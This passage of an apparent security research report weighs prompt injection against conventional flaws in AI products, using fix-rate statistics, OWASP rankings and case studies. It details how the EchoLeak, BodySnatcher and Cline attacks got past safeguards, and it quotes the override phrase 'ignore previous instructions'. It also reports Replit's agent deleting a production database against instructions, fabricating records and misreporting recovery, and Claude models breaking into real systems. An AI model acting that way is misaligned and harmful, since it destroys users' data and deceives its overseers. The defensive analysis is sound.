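Companies fixed 38.4% of the high-risk findings from Cobalt's AI tests, the lowest rate for any kind of test. The rate for APIs, probably the closest conventional comparison, was 77.3%. The gap was wider a year earlier. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) reported fix rates of 21% for generative AI, more than 75% for APIs and 69% for serious findings overall.

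Cobalt and Cyentia also report that the typical organisation, meaning one in the middle of the range, resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. The 38.4% figure appears to pool findings from every AI test, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Rates from different firms are even less comparable. BreachLock's clients fixed only 4.3% of all findings, compared with 52% at Cobalt. Differences in how the firms record repairs probably explain part of this gap.

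The 38.4% fix rate may overstate how often companies fix flaws that expose the model to attack, because it also covers conventional flaws in AI products. If 30% of the high-risk findings were conventional and companies fixed those at the API rate, they would have fixed only about 22% of the rest. The 30% is an assumption, because Cobalt doesn't publish the actual breakdown.

Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate of fixes largely to problems inside the models, which a company that rents its model often can't fix. Cobalt's 2025 report also cites a shortage of expertise and pressure to launch, and notes that many companies accept the risk. The way testers write up a finding may matter too. A finding written up as "the assistant follows instructions hidden in a CV" could stay open indefinitely, whereas developers can fix "the assistant can email candidates'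 data to any address" by restricting the recipients.

The high-risk AI findings that companies fixed took 19 days to repair in the 2025 edition and 36 days in the 2026 edition. Cobalt attributes the increase to companies starting with easy repairs and moving on to harder ones. The share of findings fixed also rose, which fits that explanation, but the figures don't show which flaws companies repaired in each period.

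### The 540% rise in bounty reports

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, which pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025 and records a 540% rise in valid prompt injection reports over the previous year. That is 6.4 times as many, but HackerOne doesn't give the number for either year.

Payments for AI flaws made up a little over $2.1 million of the $81 million in total bounties, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (2025). At HackerOne's average payment of $1,090, $2.1 million would cover about 1,900 reports, including reports of AI flaws other than prompt injection. HackerOne received 13,197 valid reports of cross-site scripting in the same year. Bounties for AI flaws may be higher or lower than average, but prompt injection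 was almost certainly a small part of the total.

Much of the increase in prompt injection reports came from more testing. The number of programmes that covered AI, or had received a valid AI report, rose by 270% to 1,121, so prompt injection reports per programme rose by about 73%. Over the same period, the share of surveyed researchers who work on AI grew from 9% to 19%, which could account for the rest of the increase. The average reward per report also rose by about 42%, as total rewards for AI flaws grew by 339% and the number of valid AI reports by 210%.

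Conventional flaws persisted alongside the new ones. Reports of cross-site scripting fell by 14%, but reports of improper access control rose by 18% to 8,787. Reports of insecure direct object references, which let someone open another person's record by changing a number in a request, rose by 29% to 6,016.

The surge in AI reports may already have ended. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026), which runs to June 2026, puts the growth in valid AI reports at 222% over two years. Growth was 210% in the first year, so it was about 4% in the second, when valid reports of all kinds rose by about 9%. The 4% figure assumes that HackerOne counted AI reports the same way each time, which it may not have, because the new edition uses categories from a later version of OWASP's list. The fastest-growing category is now system prompt leakage, in which the model reveals its standing instructions,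 up 557% in two years.

### Scope, severity and sales

Before a penetration test, the client and the testing firm agree on which systems the testers may attack and often which methods they should use. A tester hired to attack a chatbot may never see the server that stores its conversations, while one hired to check an API may have no time to try prompts. The testers' checklist also affects what they find. Kroll uses OWASP's list for LLM applications as its baseline, so its consultants look for prompt injection in every such product. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a red team that ignores the databases and cloud services around a model will probably miss important flaws.

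The products that reach a tester aren't a random sample either. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security staff in early 2025, 66% said their organisations regularly tested products with generative AI. The rest may have weaker products, or ones too simple to need much testing. Product tests also can't catch some AI incidents. About one in five respondents to Cobalt's 2026 survey reported an AI security incident, and 44% of those incidents came from employees using AI tools without approval.

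Severity ratings depend on judgement, especially when the harm comes from what the model says. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce a traditional flaw, explain it and assess its severity fairly easily. With harmful output, testers may not know how often a prompt will work, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Two firms could reasonably give the AI tutor's answers about reproduction very different ratings. A firm that classes such answers as a security finding will also report more prompt injection than one that classes them as a content safety problem.

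Cobalt, BreachLock, Kroll and HackerOne all sell both AI testing and conventional testing, so they gain more from persuading clients to buy extra tests than from moving tester-days between the two. BreachLock, for example, tells readers not to put any agent into production without a dedicated AI penetration test. Cobalt calls the risks of AI "additive", which may well be true, but a company with a fixed number of tester-days has to take the days for AI testing out of conventional testing. The clearest sign of marketing is that Cobalt, BreachLock and HackerOne all publish striking percentages about AI without the number of AI tests or reports behind them.

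### What a tester can take from these figures

Despite these biases, the results are strong enough to rule out testing only one kind of attack. Testers hired to examine AI products found SQL injection, cross-site scripting, broken access control and an outdated video library, which they would probably not have found by typing prompts into a chatbot. Microsoft, Cobalt, BreachLock and Kroll have also all used prompt injection successfully against real products, in some cases reaching private data or internal networks. Commercial bias is unlikely to have produced these results.

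Testers should spend little time showing that a prompt injection is possible, since Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. Automated tools can produce many more successful prompts, but many may repeat the same finding.

No publisher reports how many hours its testers spent on each kind of attack, so the shares of findings can't be turned into shares of time. If Cobalt's figure of 38% for prompt injection had come from a ten-day test, with two days spent on prompts, the testers would have made about two and a half times as many findings per day on prompts as on everything else. If they had spent eight days on prompts, they would have made less than a sixth as many per day on prompts as on everything else.

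## What individual breaches and exploits show

A case report follows one attack from start to finish, so it shows which controls failed and which of them could have stopped the attacker. It can prove that a route into a product works but not how often attackers take it, because researchers choose what to investigate and publish the results they find most striking.

BodySnatcher and Moltbook, two of the best-documented cases, began with conventional flaws, while EchoLeak and the compromise of the coding assistant Cline began with prompt injection. Each also involved the other kind of weakness, either in the attack itself or in what an attacker could have done next.

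### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, has an API that accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported that an outsider who knew little more than an administrator's email address could use this API to create an administrator account. The flaw is CVE-2025-12420, and AppOmni named it BodySnatcher.

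Two conventional flaws let an attacker into ServiceNow's platform. When ServiceNow added AI agents, it set up new API connections, each protected by a fixed secret that was the same for every customer. The connections then matched each sender to a ServiceNow account by email address alone, without asking for a password or a second factor. Anyone with the shared secret could therefore send messages as any user.

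AppOmni describes the risk from these two flaws alone as "relatively minimal". An attacker could send support staff a request that seemed to come from an administrator, but the replies went to an address outside the attacker's control. The agents made the flaws far more serious. Costello found a hidden chatbot workflow that would start any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to run, even one the customer had never connected to a chat channel. ServiceNow also shipped every customer the same example agent, which could create records in any database table.

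Costello told this agent to create a user and give it the administrator role. The agent's settings required confirmation before each change. An attacker would not see the request for confirmation, but could wait eight to ten seconds and send "Please proceed". After two such messages and an ordinary password reset, Costello logged in as an administrator. Human approval, one of OWASP's remedies for excessive agency, failed here because the attacker gave the approval.

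The takeover needed the agent, but Costello didn't have to trick the model, which followed what appeared to be an administrator's request. With the agents switched off, an attacker could still have impersonated users but couldn't have created the account this way. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known use by attackers. ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the example agent within a week of Costello's report. The company also updated the copies it hosts that month, according to the CVE record quoted by TechInformed.

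A penetration tester who checked how the API identifies users could have found the email-only matching. A tester who stopped at impersonation might have reported a minor phishing risk, while one who also checked which agents an impersonated administrator could start would have reported a critical flaw. A red team typing prompts into the chatbot from an ordinary account would probably have missed both flaws.

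### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code. Wiz, a cloud security firm, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors in January 2026 and within minutes found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service designed to work with a public key, so publishing the key was not itself a mistake. Supabase relies on row-level security to protect the data, which means rules that determine which rows each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so the key gave everyone full access. The database held 1.5 million API tokens, each of which let its holder take over an agent's account. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained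 keys for OpenAI's services.

None of this required a model. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the flaw independently, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone control the site's agents. Wiz reports no criminal use, but says the exposure casts doubt on the integrity of everything on the site during that period.

The same flaw also made a model-level attack possible. Wiz could edit any post, and agents read the posts, so an attacker could have added instructions to popular posts and tried to manipulate thousands of agents at once. The owner of an agent that followed those instructions would have seen a prompt injection, but Moltbook would have had to repair its database rules.

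The first repair by Moltbook's maintainers stopped visitors from reading the sensitive tables, but visitors could still edit posts, which Wiz discovered by changing one. A retest that only repeated the original query would have missed this. The maintainers closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them.

Almost any penetration test would have caught the missing rules, probably in its first hour, but testing the agents' resistance to hostile prompts would have missed them. Moltbook is therefore a strong example in favor of testing for conventional flaws first. It is weaker evidence about established companies, because a site whose founder wrote none of the code may have skipped checks that those companies routinely perform.

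### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, built an attack that could steal this information with one email to an employee. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee had never opened the email or clicked on anything.

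The email contained instructions for Copilot to find sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the stolen information, to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past each safeguard. The last column of the table adds the kind of test that could have found each gap.

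| Safeguard | How the attack got past it | Test that could find the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks emails that contain instructions for Copilot | The email reads like a request to its human recipient | Prompt injection attempts |
| Copilot should not treat outsiders' text like the company's own | Copilot puts outside email and internal files into the same prompt | Review of the product's design |
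| A filter removes external links from Copilot's answers | The filter misses links that put the address on a separate line | Hostile text fed to the filter |
| A link sends nothing until the user clicks it | The answer contains an image, which the browser loads automatically | Hostile text fed to the chat window |
| The browser loads images only from approved domains | A Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain fetches any address it receives | Conventional web testing |

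The attack needed the model because the attacker had no account and only Copilot could read the files. But testers needed to write persuasive prompts only to find the first gap. They could have found the last three by giving Copilot's interface a fixed malicious answer, the method Ma and colleagues used to test repairs. Reddy and Gujral classify the Teams gap as server-side request forgery, a conventional flaw.

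Closing any one of the last three gaps would have stopped this version of the theft from working without a click. A better classifier would have blocked this email but perhaps not a reworded one. Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking outside text as data, which has the weakness David C identified.

Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published the attack, and found no evidence that anyone had used it. The repair took about four months, compared with a week for BodySnatcher, but two cases are too few to show that injections generally take longer to fix.

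Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's importance as evidence of real attacks when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" from a production system. Only researchers are known to have used it. It was not the first demonstration either, because a researcher had shown how to extract data from Bing Chat in 2023.

### The Cline update

Of the four cases, only Cline involved a known attack by someone other than a researcher. Programmers can install Cline from npm, a public library of software packages. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version that also installed the personal assistant OpenClaw.

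Cline's developers used a bot built on Anthropic's Claude model to sort the bug reports they received on GitHub. Anyone could file a report and so put instructions in front of the model. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the security researcher Adnan Khan had published a way to exploit this on 9 February. The attack combined prompt injection with weak handling of credentials and a technique called cache poisoning. Automated jobs on GitHub can save files for later jobs to reuse, so an attacker who controls one job can plant files that a job with more privileges will run. By filing a bug report, an attacker could therefore reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

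Pelaseyed (2026), whose company Superagent works on AI security, says the unauthorised version of Cline differed from the real one only in one installation script. That version stayed available for eight hours. Cline had tens of thousands of downloads a week. Eight hours is about 5% of a week, so a steady rate would give between 500 and 5,000 downloads. The script installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, and the direct harm seems to have been small, but the script could have installed anything.

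Accounts of the timing differ. Snyk says the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, says the attacker found Khan's proof of concept before Khan announced it. Both could be right if the attacker stole the credentials early and used them later. In that case, repairing the bot on 9 February would not have protected users unless Cline had also replaced every credential the bot could expose.

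The attacker needed the model to get in. But a tester hired to attack the Cline product would probably never have seen the bot, which was part of the company's development process. A reviewer of the build system could have found the danger without writing a prompt, by checking whether any job that reads strangers' text can affect a job that publishes software. PointGuard AI reports that Cline cancelled the stolen credential and changed its publishing system so that others can better verify where a release came from.

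A month later, another attacker obtained the same kind of credential by a different route. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the attacker used a compromised automation set-up for Trivy, a security scanner, to steal the publishing token for LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to communicate with models. Two versions with a hidden backdoor then went onto PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The attacker was an autonomous AI bot, but the article mentions no manipulation of a model on the victim's side. Better protection for publishing credentials could have interrupted both attacks, so checking them covers both a conventional route and a model-level one.

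### Thirty-six attacks on models

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has become a way to deliver malware, which they call promptware. Their framework has seven stages. The attacker gets instructions into the prompt, overcomes the model's restrictions and may have the model explore its surroundings. The instructions can then persist in memory or stored documents, fetch new commands, spread to other systems and do the intended damage. Attackers can skip stages, and none of the 36 attacks uses more than five.

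| Period | Entries | Coding assistants | Four or more stages | Spread to other agents or systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 7 | 15 | 8 |

The clearest change is the rise in attacks on coding assistants, which are absent until 2025 and then make up a third of the entries. The share is closer to half if it includes AgentHopper, a self-spreading attack on coding assistants, and two attacks on the programming agent Devin, all of which Brodt and colleagues put in other categories. They attribute the rise to the assistants' ability to run code and their access to credentials.

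The increase in complexity is less certain. Attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% of entries in 2024 to 71% in the last period, a difference of about three attacks. The paper also gives different totals for these attacks, with 15 in the introduction, 21 in the abstract and 22 in the detailed results. Some of the stages are also loosely defined. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because Copilot mixed the email with internal files, which Brodt and colleagues treat as overcoming the model's restrictions.

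Brodt and colleagues don't say how many of their 36 entries are demonstrations. Judging by their descriptions and references, 35 are, including *The Guardian*'s test of ChatGPT's search tool. A note on that test also mentions a cryptocurrency theft but gives no details. The one exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to transfer $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try this, so even this case is weak evidence about crime against ordinary companies.

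Another theft shows how easily an incident can be miscategorised. Outside their list of 36, Brodt and colleagues cite aixbt, a cryptocurrency agent that lost about $100,000, as an example of financial harm from promptware. According to the headline of one of the two news reports they cite, the cause was unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard. If so, the attacker got past a conventional control and then gave the agent orders, as in BodySnatcher.

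The growth from three entries to 21 also partly reflects the work of a few researchers. Johann Rehberger is responsible for 12 of the 36 entries, and Ben Nassi, one of the paper's authors, worked on three more. Eight of the 21 most recent entries date from August 2025, and four of those are Rehberger's. Without those four, the last period would have 17 entries, even with no change in criminal activity.

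Brodt and colleagues deliberately left conventional exploits of AI products out of their collection, so it can't be used to decide which kind of attack to test for first. It does show that attacks on the model can work against products from many companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce, so no single developer's carelessness explains them. Testers can also use the collection to decide what to check after an injection succeeds. In the attacks on Devin and on Claude's computer-use tool, for example, Rehberger used the injection only to run code on the machine, then installed conventional malware to keep control of it. A team could limit that damage by restricting what the machine can run and which addresses it can contact.

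### What changed in OWASP's report

OWASP's evidence has changed in a similar way. It published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June 2026. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the new one cites CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. OWASP had begun this change by December 2025, when it published a Top 10 for agentic applications that included real incidents, such as EchoLeak as an example of agent goal hijacking (OWASP, 2025).

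Coding agents dominate the new edition, as they do the recent promptware entries. They make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow automation tool n8n has the most security advisories, with 57, followed by the coding agent Claude Code with 22. These counts depend heavily on which projects OWASP includes and how it counts advisories. OpenClaw isn't in OWASP's top five, although the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted would put it far ahead of n8n.

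The figures in a Help Net Security article don't establish its headline claim that prompt injection causes most agent security failures in production. The main figure is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list, but those six could cover most incidents or very few. Some of the article's examples need no injection. In one, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an outside service, released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line that stole data. A tester could look for that line by comparing versions of the code.

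The new edition also includes a scheme for deciding whether an organisation is ready to use a particular agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes six types of deployment, from tools that staff use without permission to agents built in-house, and four levels of oversight. An organisation whose oversight is too weak for its agent should add controls or reduce the agent's permissions. John Sotiropoulos, who helps lead the OWASP project, advises starting with the most advanced agents in use and the riskiest work they do. This advice helps a company with several AI products decide which to test first, but not how to divide the days in each test between ordinary software flaws and attacks on the model.

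### Failures without an attacker

One case in OWASP's report was an accident rather than an attack. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also made up thousands of records and wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. OWASP argues that an attacker would exploit the same permissions through prompt injection, and that safety and security teams should therefore work together on agents that act on live data.

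In 2026 several AI agents entered other organisations' systems while being tested. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models were pursuing the tasks the testers had set, and no outsider had manipulated them.

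If testers divide their time only between conventional flaws and attacks on the model, they have none left for failures like these. To look for them, testers would give the agent ordinary tasks in a realistic copy of its environment and record everything it does, including when an instruction conflicts with the easiest way to finish. Some of the necessary checks overlap with conventional testing. With read-only access to the production database, Replit's assistant couldn't have deleted the data, whether an attacker had instructed it to or the model had made an error.

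## Whether attacks on models are rare or go unrecorded

Researchers staged almost all the attacks on models that Brodt and colleagues collected, and there are few known cases of criminals using prompt injection against a company. Criminals may rarely try it, defences may stop most attempts, or attacks may succeed without anyone noticing. Any of these would explain why so few cases are known, but each calls for different tests. OWASP faced this problem in 2026, when it first compared its ranking of LLM risks with incident data.

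### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP (2026) ranked the risks in the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications by combining a vote by practitioners with incident data. The security firm ReversingLabs, which interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type of risk. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

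Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the new ranking and the main places where the vote and the incidents disagreed.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | not given |
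| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | not given |
| Unbounded consumption (running up computing costs) | 10 | 6 | not given |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | not given |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in retrieval stores) | 8 | 9 | not given |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | not given |

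Incident counts alone would have left prompt injection out of the ten, which means only that at least ten other risks had as many incidents or more. If OWASP assigned each incident to only one risk, prompt injection could still account for up to about 600 of the 6,639 incidents, or 9%, though the real number may be far lower.

Prompt injection stayed first because of practitioners' opinion, but the weights don't fully explain how. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would have scored 3.5 at best (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure would have taken first place with a score of 2 if it came second on both measures. So either voters put prompt injection a long way ahead, or OWASP limited how far the incidents could move an entry. ReversingLabs and Invicti give the weights but not the formula.

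The incident count doesn't measure attacks either. A record in a vulnerability database shows that a flaw existed, whether or not anyone exploited it, and a database of AI harm includes accidents. Mend.io, which sells security tools, argues in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that voters were thinking about attackers, while many of the recorded failures happened without one, because the model was wrong and something downstream relied on it. Models make mistakes every day without being attacked, so misinformation could easily outrank any kind of attack. Vulnerability databases are also a poor place to look for prompt injection, since their records have no field for a model's involvement.

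Other collections give very different impressions. The security firm Adversa AI attributed 35% of real-world AI security incidents to "simple prompts", about four times the largest share prompt injection could have under OWASP's ranking. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset, has 7,725 entries, close to the number in OWASP's collection, though the similarity doesn't show that OWASP used it. Its rules allow published vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as entries. It also has an entry for each probe in garak, a tool that scans models for weaknesses. The probes are tests that anyone can run, so those entries aren't evidence of crime.

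Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates incidents that harmed a real party from researchers' demonstrations that harm was possible. It includes the caveat that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." It also omits the number of agents in use, so readers can't tell whether a rising count only reflects more agents.

### Attacks that fail and attacks that nobody sees

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a *defence effect*, in which teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that defences are working. Another possible explanation is *underdetection*, where the attacks succeed but nobody recognises them.

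What a tester should do depends on why few attacks on models are recorded. If defences are stopping real attacks, the company needs to keep testing those defences, especially after it changes the model or adds a tool, because a lapse would let in attackers who are already trying. If attacks are succeeding unseen, finding one more prompt that works adds little. The tester should instead carry out a harmless prompt injection and check whether the security team notices, and whether it can reconstruct what happened from the logs. If hardly anyone is attacking the model, both tests can wait until the team has dealt with flaws that attackers do use, unless a single successful attack would be disastrous.

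A simple formula separates the explanations:

recorded incidents = attempts × success × detection × correct attribution × disclosure

The first term is the number of attacks. Each later term is the share of remaining cases that pass the next stage: the attack works, someone notices the harm, an investigator identifies the manipulated model as the cause, and the company or a researcher makes the case public. With the invented figures below, each of the three explanations gives exactly one recorded incident.

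| Explanation | Attempts | Success | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure | Successful attacks | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers try | 200 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| Defences stop most attempts | 20,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| Most successes go unseen | 20,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 20% | 2,000 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the database can't tell which row is true, although the last row has a hundred times as many victims as the others. More than one factor may be low at once.

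### How each factor could be low

Criminals may have had little reason to attack models until recently. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up its list, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. Criminals can rarely profit from manipulating a chatbot that can only produce text. Even when an agent holds something valuable, a stolen password may be an easier way to get it.

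An attack's success rate depends on both the model's resistance and what the model can reach. Wilson said that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If that is right, a low success rate must come mainly from limits on what the model can reach. A company could then have few incidents even though its model is easy to manipulate.

Model-level attacks differ from others most in how hard they are to detect, because a manipulated agent uses a valid login and, as Airia argues, the usual logs leave out its prompts. Running tools with the user's permissions rather than the agent's own, a common precaution that the testing firm Citadelo recommends, limits the damage but can make an attack harder to trace. Unless the log also identifies the agent, the user will appear to have fetched the data.

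Someone who notices the harm may still blame the wrong cause. If hidden text in a CV makes a recruiting assistant rank a weak candidate first, the recruiter sees a bad recommendation and will probably conclude that the model made a mistake. Some of the incidents that OWASP counted as misinformation could have begun this way. Even when investigators understand an attack, classification can hide its cause. Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection can lead to the disclosure of sensitive information, so the same theft could fit either of the top two entries on OWASP's list. Poor attribution can also add false cases. The theft from aixbt became an example of promptware, although the attacker seems to have broken into a dashboard.

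Disclosure is largely voluntary. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public and experts, according to MIT's notes on an incident tracker built on it. Companies can also keep quiet about flaws in products they host, as three large AI developers did after Aonan Guan's injections. A new European reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that it is not aimed at these gaps.

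### Problems with explaining away the low count

Conventional breaches go unrecorded too. A thief who logs in with a stolen password can look like a legitimate user, and companies are no more willing to publicise a broken access check than a manipulated model. If nine out of ten attacks of each kind go unrecorded, the recorded share of attacks on models is still accurate. The records understate that share only if attacks on models go unrecorded more often. The best reason to think they do is that companies have long kept logs of logins and web requests, but many don't keep prompts and tool calls. This makes a larger undercount plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

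The defence effect also has a weakness, because working to prevent a flaw doesn't necessarily keep it out of the record. Developers have fought SQL injection for decades, yet it was the most common finding in Cobalt's tests of LLM products in 2024. Companies also don't seem to be working uniformly hard on securing AI products, since Cobalt's clients left most of the high-risk findings in them unfixed.

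Invicti accepts that strong defences reduce the number of incidents, but it also describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route of attack. Strong defences can't explain a shortage of incidents there. Either attackers haven't found this route worthwhile yet or they are using it without being detected.

Invicti concludes from the low count that the defences are working and that companies can't give prompt injection a lower priority. A high count would have supported the same priority, so the count isn't evidence for it. The priority needs other support, such as the damage an injection could do.

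Researchers can test each explanation by looking beyond the number of incidents. If defences are preventing incidents, companies' logs should contain many blocked attacks, and companies with weak defences should suffer more successful ones. Thorough logs would also show whether successful attacks are going unnoticed or attacks are rare. Enkrypt AI's registry records whether a safeguard was present and whether it held, which could help test the effect of defences. However, attacks that a safeguard stops completely seldom become public, so the registry can't replace companies' own logs.

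### Injected text on the public web

Researchers can measure attempts without waiting for victims to report them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and looked for them on 1.2 billion pages and in the headers servers send with each page.

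The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from pages that only discuss prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles, so two reviewers removed them using rules and manual inspection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

Instructions aimed at models are already on the public web, but most of them don't look like attempted theft. Of those found in Common Crawl, 80.6% came from website operators, who put them on their own sites, 17.6% from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting jobs, and 1.8% from users' comments and similar contributions. Many operators seem to want to detect AI crawlers or keep them from using their content. The most widespread template is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are instructions to write a story,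 to treat the page as the only authority on its subject or to send the user to a different website. None of the ten most widespread templates includes a request for private data.

The injections are also rare on the web, appearing on about eight pages per million, so an agent that opened pages at random would encounter one roughly every 124,000 pages. Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models follow such text by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. At that rate, the agent would follow an injection about once every 1.55 million pages. When the input preserved the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish hidden comments from the main text, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

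These figures are evidence against widespread, indiscriminate attacks using crude methods on AI products that browse the web, but much weaker evidence about targeted attacks. A search for known phrases misses an email like the one in EchoLeak, which reads like an ordinary request to a person. Common Crawl doesn't contain private inboxes, shared documents or CVs, and an attacker who wants one company's data will put the instructions where that company's agent is sure to read them. Asking a model to summarise a page also doesn't test whether it would misuse a tool.

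Honeypots could be used to measure the later stages. A honeypot is a decoy meant to attract attacks, in this case an agent with fake data and a working inbox. Because the operators record every prompt and tool call, they should see successful attacks as well as failed ones. They would learn little about criminals who pick their victims, because those criminals would not pick a company that doesn't exist.

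Model providers are in a better position to look for targeted attacks, because they process prompts from many real customers. The data they collect from running the service could show how many suspicious instructions arrive and how many their filters block. But their count would not include attacks that get past the filter because they look harmless. A provider that counted suspicious phrases without checking them could also report twice as many attempts as there were, since more than half of the phrases that matched in Common Crawl turned out not to be injections. Providers can count attempts more reliably than successes, because they may not know whether a customer wanted its agent to send a particular email.

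### Estimating incidents missing from every list

Biologists who can't count every fish in a lake use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. Suppose one list has 40 successful prompt injections, another has 30, and they share six. The first list contains six of the second list's 30 incidents, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list's 40 incidents are about 20% of the total, which is therefore about 200. Together the lists contain 64 different incidents, so about 136 are missing from both.

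The estimate is sensitive to the small number of shared incidents. With three instead of six, it would be 400, and with nine it would be 133. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 181, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80 to 280. The estimate also rises if the compilers describe the same attack under two names and nobody notices, because the counted overlap shrinks.

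Independence is the harder requirement, because an incident's presence on one list must not make it more or less likely to appear on the other. Real lists often draw on the same sources. PointGuard AI has documented nearly 80 incidents using sources that include the AI Incident Database, GitHub and the US national vulnerability database. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* also uses all three. Famous cases such as EchoLeak are also likely to appear on every list, even if the compilers work independently. Both problems make the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If shared sources raised the overlap in the example from six to 20, the estimated total would fall from 200 to 60.

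Two lists with different inclusion rules can cause the opposite error. If one compiler accepts only published vulnerabilities and the other only cases of real harm, the lists will share few entries even if each is nearly complete, and the formula will produce a total that is much too high. A better pair might be the injections a model provider detected and those its customers found through their own investigations, provided neither had told the other.

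Capture-recapture assumes that every incident has some chance of appearing on each list, so even ideal lists can't account for attacks that nobody is able to detect. If 200 injections left enough evidence to be discovered and another 1,000 left none, two good lists would still give an estimate of about 200. The method can therefore help with low disclosure, where different people know about different incidents, but not with attacks that left no usable logs.

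A company can estimate its own detection rate by planting attacks. Testers might hide harmless instructions in 50 CVs, confirm that the assistant followed each one, and count how many the security team reports. If the team catches five, its detection rate is about 10%. If it also finds two real injections in the same period, the true number may be nearer 20. Such small counts leave a wide margin of error, and real attackers may hide their instructions better than the testers did. If the team catches none of the 50, a clean incident record is almost no evidence that the product is safe from prompt injection.

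## What experiments show about agents with tools

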